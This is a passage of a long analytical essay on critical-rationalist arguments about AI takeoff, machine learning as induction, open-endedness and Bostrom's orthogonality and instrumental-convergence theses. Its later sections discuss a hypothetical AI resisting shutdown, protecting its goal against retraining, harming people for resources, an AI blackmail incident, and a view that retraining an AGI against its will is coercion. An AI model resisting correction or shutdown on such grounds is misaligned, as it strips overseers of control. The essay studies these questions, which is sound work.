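Nielson's view is more complicated than that of some readers of Deutsch, who would reject the takeoff argument at an earlier step by denying that today's AI creates any knowledge. On his podcast ToKCast, Hall says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the takeoff scenario *AI 2027* all misunderstand how new explanations arise.

In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) argue that "induction" has two meanings. They use the distinction to explain why machine learning, which textbooks describe as induction, works even though Popper held that there is no such thing. Popper rejected "Baconian" induction, which would derive a law about all swans from observations of white ones, and they agree that it doesn't exist. "Statistical" induction, which uses a sample to estimate how common white swans are, does exist, but it yields rules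 of thumb rather than explanations. A careful sample in sixteenth-century Europe would have put the share of white swans at 100 per cent, because the black ones lived in Australia. To do better, the sampler would have needed a theory that location matters.

The paper's main subject is Donald Campbell, who extended Popper's theory into a claim about nature. Campbell thought that every increase in knowledge comes from producing variations and keeping the ones that work. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, does this when it bumps into something and tries one direction after another until it finds a clear path. Nielson and Elton describe training a neural network as two such processes, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a program measures the network's error, calculates which small change to the network's internal numbers would reduce it, makes the change and repeats. In the outer loop,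 the program tries different settings for the training itself.

Nielson and Elton also looked for exceptions to Campbell's claim that variation and selection is the only source of knowledge, and concluded that he may be wrong. For example, a program can fit a straight line to data by gradual adjustment, but it can also find the best line in a single calculation by solving the "normal equations", without trying and discarding any candidates.

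Masrani, who works in machine learning, criticised the paper at length in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* (2023). He thought there was no real puzzle, because Popper had already solved it. Popper imagined an "inductive machine" that watches steel and brass balls roll out of a pipe, counts them and finds regularities. He agreed that the machine could learn, but said it succeeds because its builders arranged a little world in which simple counting works. No amount of counting, he argued, can establish whether the real world is like that. Masrani makes the same argument about machine learning, which he says works because people choose suitable data.

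Masrani also complained that the theory of variation and selection is so broad that nothing falls outside it. Nielson and Elton had offered naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, as an exception, but Masrani showed that it too compares candidate answers and keeps the best. And because the paper defines knowledge creation as the improvement of variants, using the paper to prove that AI creates knowledge would be circular.

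Elton agreed with the criticisms "100%" and said he and Nielson had rushed the paper. Nielson accepted that naive Bayes was a bad example but still defended the straight line as one. He replied that he had been trying to refute Campbell's theory, not to show that AI algorithms create knowledge. He has given reasons to doubt that there is a sharp distinction between machine learning and the growth of knowledge, but he hasn't proved that there isn't one.

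He returned to the subject in episode 91, where he argued that Popper and Tom Mitchell had made the same argument without knowing it. In Mitchell's version, objects have three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting the kinds into two classes. After a learner has been shown the right class for seven kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. The data fit both rules equally well, so the learner needs a prior leaning towards one, which Mitchell calls a bias and Popper would call a conjecture. According to Nielson and Johansen, Mitchell and Popper differ only in how they use the word "induction".

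Specialists still disagree about where induction occurs in machine learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as "automated induction", while *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) places induction after the learning, when someone applies the chosen hypothesis to new cases. The source of the bias matters more for takeoff. As long as people have to supply the bias, the data and the measure of success, AI can progress only as fast as people find good problems to set. A system that revised its own biases and chose its own problems would not have this limit.

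### Open-endedness

AI researchers call the missing ability open-endedness, and Nielson devoted episode 74 to it. Biological evolution has kept producing new kinds of things for billions of years. Programs that imitate evolution either solve the task their programmers set or get stuck on it, and then produce nothing more of interest. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher whom Nielson interviewed in episode 96, partly blames their fixed goals. In an experiment by Stanley's team, simulated robots had to escape a maze. When the program favoured robots that ended up near the exit, it bred robots that ran into dead ends close to the exit. Robots escaped far more often when the program instead favoured those that did something no earlier robot had done.

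Deutsch makes a similar distinction. He told Patel that a program might make money by spotting trades that people miss, but that no program short of an AGI could have thought that a smartphone would be good to have. Critics of this view answer that a machine needn't be universal to be important. *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025) gives medical diagnosis and financial analysis as examples of narrow abilities that would stay valuable even after someone built an AGI.

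In Bostrom's takeoff formula, the problem of open-endedness is a claim about difficulty. An AI can work on faster training code or lower error rates because both are well-defined goals. If a long enough series of such goals leads to superintelligence, takeoff doesn't require open-endedness. But if the series runs out and the next step needs a question nobody has thought to ask, difficulty rises steeply and the AI's improvement slows.

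Nielson's recorded comments on particular AI systems are dated and less developed than his theory. His co-author Elton (2020) could still write, in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, that AI systems struggled to adapt to situations outside their training data. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Nielson used episode 70 to review Microsoft's paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's criticisms of it. In the episode notes, Nielson and Johansen asked whether a program like ChatGPT has any relationship to AGI, but gave no answer.

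By May 2025 the question had changed to whether it "really, truly" makes sense to think that OpenAI and DeepMind are not at least an important stepping stone to human-level creativity (notes to episode 108). Nielson and Johansen don't answer this one either, but the wording suggests doubt about that view.

### Testing the objections

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* dismisses AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, arguing that its programmers supplied the creativity. One reader responded by pointing to AlphaZero, then a new successor, which had taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. A defender of the post replied that AlphaZero's programmers still knew something it didn't, that practising against oneself works for chess but not for poetry. A reader also cited Adam and Eve, a pair of robot scientists that form hypotheses about yeast, design experiments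 that could falsify as many of them as possible, and run the experiments in an automated laboratory. According to that reader, the robots rediscovered parts of cell biology, and later versions made new discoveries about several genes.

If that is right, it counts against the idea that AI only rearranges what people already know, because people couldn't have supplied facts they didn't have. A critic could still say that a finding about yeast genes isn't knowledge in Deutsch's sense, but the ratchet allows that defense only if the critic had said so beforehand.

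The all-or-nothing view of AGI is harder to defend. The post's author predicted a sudden jump to universality, with no gradual climb through systems able to solve "an ever widening repertoire of problems". Language models have since gone from writing passable paragraphs to programming and then to research mathematics, which looks very much like a gradual climb. The same author holds that anything able to create some knowledge can create all of it. If so, either the laboratory robots Adam and Eve created no knowledge about yeast, or they are already universal explainers. Nielson can avoid this choice because he had already conceded that something can reason to a degree without being universal.

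These examples don't contradict Deutsch's claim about the reach of human understanding. Biologists can understand what a robot scientist reports about yeast, and Go players can study AlphaZero's games, even if they need a long time to see the point of a move.

Dan Gish asked Nielson whether people's inability to understand language models refutes the universal explainer hypothesis, and Nielson discussed the question in episode 87, *Is the Universal Explainer Hypothesis Falsifiable?* This inability doesn't refute the hypothesis, since people may understand the models later. For the same reason, it is hard to see what would refute it. No delay in human understanding could contradict the hypothesis, so even if it is true, people may not understand an AI in time to control it.

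None of this settles how fast AI could improve itself, but Bostrom's formula suggests measuring whether progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research and effort grows. If difficulty grows just as quickly, progress continues at the same rate, as in the straight-line case. If progress speeds up, effort is growing faster than difficulty, which would be evidence against the view that AI can't accelerate its own development.

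Researchers would have to separate AI's contribution to research effort from that of extra staff and chips. Even then, they couldn't tell from a burst of acceleration how long it would last, because research could later become hard enough to offset the added effort.

The open-endedness objection holds up best. People chose Go for AlphaZero and yeast for Adam and Eve, and decided what would count as success. These systems are more elaborate versions of Popper's inductive machine, working in a world that their builders arranged. Critics who rely on this objection should now make a prediction of their own. They might predict, for example, that no AI will pose a problem nobody had thought of and solve it with a theory that scientists go on to use. If an AI does this, they should give up the objection.

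## Would a superintelligent AI keep a harmful goal?

Even an AI that quickly surpassed human abilities would threaten humanity only if it had a harmful goal and kept it long enough to act on it. The standard argument that this could happen comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is about which goals a very intelligent system could have, and his instrumental convergence thesis is about what it would do to achieve them.

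### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent, so a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

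Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a very complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay clever for long. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom argues that this man could be a brilliant planner even if he is irrational, which is all the thesis requires. Critics can make the thesis false by counting good judgement about what to want as part of intelligence, but then they are using a different definition of intelligence from Bostrom's.

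According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the paperclip AI has a reason to stay switched on, as any agent with unfinished work does. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because if someone changed the goal to making staples, there would be fewer paperclips. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". More intelligence, better technology and more raw material would also help it make paperclips. The AI could harm people without hating them, because they might get in its way and their bodies contain matter it could use.

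A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit an AI's use of resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as each check made it slightly more certain and sacrificed nothing else it valued.

Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents would probably behave like this. He says rivals of similar power would complicate this, and he lists cases in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. It might do so to win the trust of partners who can inspect its goals, or because it already wants to become compassionate. He compares this to people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they don't yet much like children. So Bostrom thinks an agent changes its final goals when the change serves something it already wants.

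### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so the doom argument also depends on the much stronger claim that people are likely to build a superintelligence with a terrible goal. Bostrom warns in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He supports the stronger claim with little more than the remark that an AI devoted to calculating pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one with human values.

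Bostrom's expectation of simple, inhuman goals was reasonable in 2012, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing the goal down, because pi is much easier to define than kindness. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, without anyone writing down a final goal. This weakens Bostrom's reasoning, so the stronger claim now depends on Soares's argument that developers don't understand what their training produces.

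Bostrom also thought that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motivations, though he warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* similarly predicts that AIs would start out in human culture, absorb its good and bad ideas, and end up with the same capacity for good and evil as people. Training on human writing has made this prediction more plausible, but an AI can learn what people value without sharing those values.

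Nielson and Johansen don't name either of Bostrom's theses in their show notes, so the notes don't show what Nielson thinks of them. Other people make the main critical-rationalist objection, and some of what Nielson has said about human minds counts against that objection.

### The goal-revision objection

*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, an unsigned essay from about January 2021, sets out the objection before trying to answer it. Its writer had argued with critical rationalists on Twitter and reports that they accepted the summary. In outline, it runs:

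1. To outwit humanity, an AI would have to create new explanations.
2. Creating explanations means guessing at ideas and criticising them, including one's own.
3. A mind's goals are ideas too.
4. So a mind creative enough to outwit humanity can criticise its goals, and will tend to improve them.

People are born with a fear of heights, but some learn to love skydiving. On Nielson's view, an AGI could revise its values in the same way, and engineers who tried to stop it would either wreck its creativity or produce a "slave-monstrosity" with frozen values. Deutsch goes further in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". If he is right, a paperclip maximiser that can outthink humanity is close to a contradiction.

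The last step in the argument goes from what a mind can do to what it will do. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* agrees that an AGI's goals would be ideas, and expects them to change more easily than a person's because an AI could edit its own code. But it argues that an agent can judge a goal only by other goals it holds. A student deciding whether to become a doctor might ask if the job would make him happy, save lives or pay well. If somebody tells him to spend his life painting things orange instead, because then there would be more orange things in the world, he will ignore the advice even though the reasoning is valid. He could also question why he wants money, but only by considering other goals, such as security or holidays. Eventually he would reach either goals he holds for no further reason or goals that support one another.

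Popperians have reason to dislike this picture, in which every goal rests on another, down to some foundation. Popper thought knowledge had no foundation and didn't need one. People also guess at new goals, and they drop old ones when they learn those were based on a mistake. But the student will care that doctors earn less than he thought only if he wanted the money, and a new goal still has to appeal to him. Criticism may change a mind's goals a great deal, but nothing in the process steers them towards human morality.

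People also have conflicting goals, which gives them more to criticise, while the paperclip maximiser has only one goal. Critical rationalists doubt that such a mind could do science, which takes curiosity and a willingness to give up favourite ideas. Bostrom's view implies that it could, by ruthlessly criticising every theory and plan for its effect on paperclip production while never questioning the goal itself. Nobody has built a mind that would settle this, but people are often critical about one thing and not another. Fritz Haber, who won a Nobel Prize for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air, also directed Germany's first large chlorine attack, in 1915. Although he could have changed his mind, he went on defending gas warfare after the war.

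In episode 137, Nielson and Johansen interviewed Ray Scott Percival, a critical rationalist who argues that people care about truth and that good ideas therefore have an advantage over "mind viruses". That is a reason to expect harmful goals to lose eventually in a society with plenty of critics, but an AI could act on one much sooner. According to the Twitter summary, critical rationalists accept that a powerful AI might get "hung up" on a bad idea and do a lot of damage before it got unstuck, but they don't think this makes doom the default.

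Nielson's discussions of mental illness give another reason for doubt. In the notes to episode 46, Nielson and Johansen "sadly admit" that some personality disorders are so serious that there is currently little hope of helping people with them, and that these people may not even know anything is wrong. They expect that to change as knowledge grows, and they ask whether it is relevant to AGI safety. It is relevant because if a universal explainer can live a whole life without correcting a harmful trait, universality doesn't guarantee that an AI will correct a harmful goal.

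### Would better reasoning produce better values?

Goal revision would protect humanity only if the AI revised its goals in the right direction. That seems to require objective moral knowledge, meaning that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks and that a mind can discover which ones. Deutsch believes this, and thinks moral knowledge grows through guesswork and criticism, as scientific knowledge does.

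Nielson debated the question with his Bayesian guest Ivan Phillips in episode 71. In the notes, Nielson and Johansen ask whether objective morality makes sense given "Hume's guillotine", David Hume's point that no claim about what ought to be follows logically from facts alone. They also ask whether anyone can live as though morality were subjective. The notes don't include Nielson's answer.

Popper's theory of knowledge suggests a reply to Hume's argument that facts don't logically imply moral claims. Observations don't logically imply scientific theories either, yet science makes progress, so perhaps people can also guess at moral theories and find the errors in them. But it's hard to say what counts as a moral error. A failed prediction is a problem for a physicist whatever she wants, while it's much less clear what would be a comparable problem for someone who denied that suffering was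 bad.

Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis could be true even if morality were objective, because a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Deutsch can't accept this about a universal explainer, which could come to understand moral facts too. The question between them is whether a mind could fully understand why murder is wrong and still not care. Hume thought it could, because in his view beliefs don't move anyone to act without a desire.

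Psychopathy looks like a human example. In episode 48, Nielson and Johansen call its extreme heritability in some children the strongest problem they know of for reconciling genetics with universality. A defender of Deutsch could say that psychopaths don't really understand morality, but Popper's ratchet forbids this kind of repair unless their understanding can be tested apart from their behaviour.

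A better argument, from Deutsch, is that knowledge grows fastest where people tell the truth and tolerate criticism. An AI that made rapid progress might therefore need some decent values, but it might need them only when dealing with its own copies. Scientists in wartime laboratories have been honest with one another while designing weapons to use on other people.

Some AI safety researchers have also moved towards objective morality. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, until recently directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency. In Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he discusses his turn to moral realism and why he has lowered his estimate of the chance of AI doom to 5 per cent. His change of mind shows that the idea isn't limited to Deutsch's readers, but it isn't evidence that AIs will discover morality and act on it.

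### Steering an AGI as genes steer people

In episode 49 Nielson starts from biology, without assuming that an AGI would reason its way to good values. He had spent the previous two episodes asking how genes could influence a universal explainer. In the notes, Nielson and Johansen list several ways. Genes affect how the parts of the brain grow, what a person perceives and what holds their attention. They make some things pleasant and others painful. They also shape bodies, and a culture then treats people differently according to how they look. Feelings, on this account, are older than ideas and distinct from them. Hunger, for example, draws a person's attention to food without preventing them from thinking about other things.

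One question in the notes is what would stop people from giving an AGI an "alignment and safety 'program'" if genes can give one to a universal explainer. Genes influence people without wrecking their creativity or freezing their values, which undermines the claim that engineers must do one or the other to an AGI. Designers also wouldn't need to foresee an AGI's ideas, just as genes can make burns painful without encoding anything about stoves.

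This might not make an AGI safe. People can overcome their inclinations, as when they go on hunger strike until they die or eat chillies because they burn. Genes can still spread as long as most people eat most of the time, but a single powerful AGI that overcame its inclinations might be enough to cause a disaster. Human designers have advantages over natural selection, since they can test a system, look inside it and start again, but they could still get the wiring wrong. An AGI that took pleasure in the wrong things would be a universal explainer under constant pressure towards a harmful goal, and it would need the same strength of mind to resist as a hunger striker needs to refuse food.

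The notes to episode 49 continue, "But even if we can, should we?" Critical rationalists who think an AGI would be a person tend to say no. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* holds that AIs would have rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, that violating those rights would risk war, and that people should persuade AIs as good parents persuade children. The post also holds that nobody can upload values into a mind, because a mind has to recreate each idea for itself. That claim doesn't rule out the approach in episode 49, because adjusting pleasure and pain isn't uploading ideas.

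Pain seems the worst method morally, because it punishes a mind for what it thinks. An AGI that enjoyed helping people is harder to judge. The hosts of Conspicuous Cognition call this the "House Elf Problem". One is sympathetic to the view that creating AIs that love being servants would be fine, and the other is much less sympathetic.

Any AGI must start with some inclinations it didn't choose, as children do, so designers can't avoid the question by leaving its mind alone. According to Nielson and Johansen, Johansen asked Deutsch in episode 100 whether genes try to coerce people. In episode 135, Nielson asked whether "coercion" has a definite meaning or just means "whatever I dislike". A workable definition would have to separate giving a new mind its first preferences from overriding preferences it already has. By that standard, designing an AGI to be kind might be acceptable, but retraining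 it against its will would be coercion, and retraining is how engineers would correct a mistake in the design.

### Obedient machines and disobedient people

Some critical rationalists sum up the difference between AI and people with the slogan that AI is obedient and people are disobedient. Deutsch considers disobedience essential to an AGI but admits that it is hard to test for. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021), he imagines a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject and tests pupils on it at the end of term. He calls this "paradoxical", since a pupil who disobeys on demand is obeying.

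Nielson discussed the slogan with Dan Gish in episode 108, and the episode notes include the question of what critical rationalists mean by it. He criticised it in episode 121, which is about beliefs. Nielson and Johansen say that he used "the disobedience criteria" to illustrate the value and the dangers of "mythic belief systems", which people need but which can confuse their reasoning. This suggests that he thinks the slogan inspires critical rationalists more than it explains AI.

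There are good reasons to doubt that obedience separates machines from people. If "obedient" means following a program, people are obedient too on Deutsch's own theory, since he thinks the brain is a computer. If it means doing what one is told, plenty of things disobey without being people. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to walk into traffic, a skill they call intelligent disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI should have this skill too. She agrees that most AI systems designed to work with people are "rigidly obedient", but treats this as a design choice that can make them unsafe. She proposes a scale of levels of agency, and on her account engineers can build in disobedience to different degrees.

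The slogan wouldn't be reassuring even if it were true. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it does exactly what its goal requires.

### Does danger require a universal explainer?

The goal-revision objection applies only to minds that can criticise any idea, and many of the people who make it deny that today's AI can do this. In *Interesting Article*, Nielson wrote in 2018 that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was "CLEARLY the wrong path to AGI". If so, the objection gives no reassurance about systems built with deep learning, because nobody should expect them to revise their goals. Another member of the thread observed that even programs that imitate evolution depend on a score that people design and the programs have little or no freedom to change. This was meant to show how far such programs are from being people, but it also means that a program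 can't detect that its score was badly chosen.

The usual answer is that systems without real creativity could never be cunning enough to be extremely dangerous. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* questions whether the line between narrow and general AI is that sharp, comparing the two to dogs and people, which differ in important ways but also share a lot. It also raises the concern that people could lose control of civilisation by handing more and more of its key functions to AIs that are powerful but not general. These AIs wouldn't have to outwit anyone, because people would have given them control.

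Nielson can't easily give the usual answer, because he accepts that something can reason to a degree without being a universal explainer. Bostrom's argument requires only that a system be good at predicting and planning, not that it be a universal explainer, and he allows that a very capable system might have nothing like human beliefs or desires. If a program could work out that its operators were about to switch it off and that this would lower its score, it would have an instrumental reason to stop them, even if it could never invent a scientific theory.

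How far planning can go without creativity is an open question, and critical rationalists may be right that defeating humanity would require new explanations. But a system could do serious harm without coming close to defeating humanity.

A single harmful act, such as the blackmail by the language model Claude Opus 4 that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, also can't show that a system has a lasting harmful goal. To show that, researchers would have to find a system pursuing the same aim across many different tasks. To show goal-content integrity, they would also have to find it resisting attempts to train the aim away.
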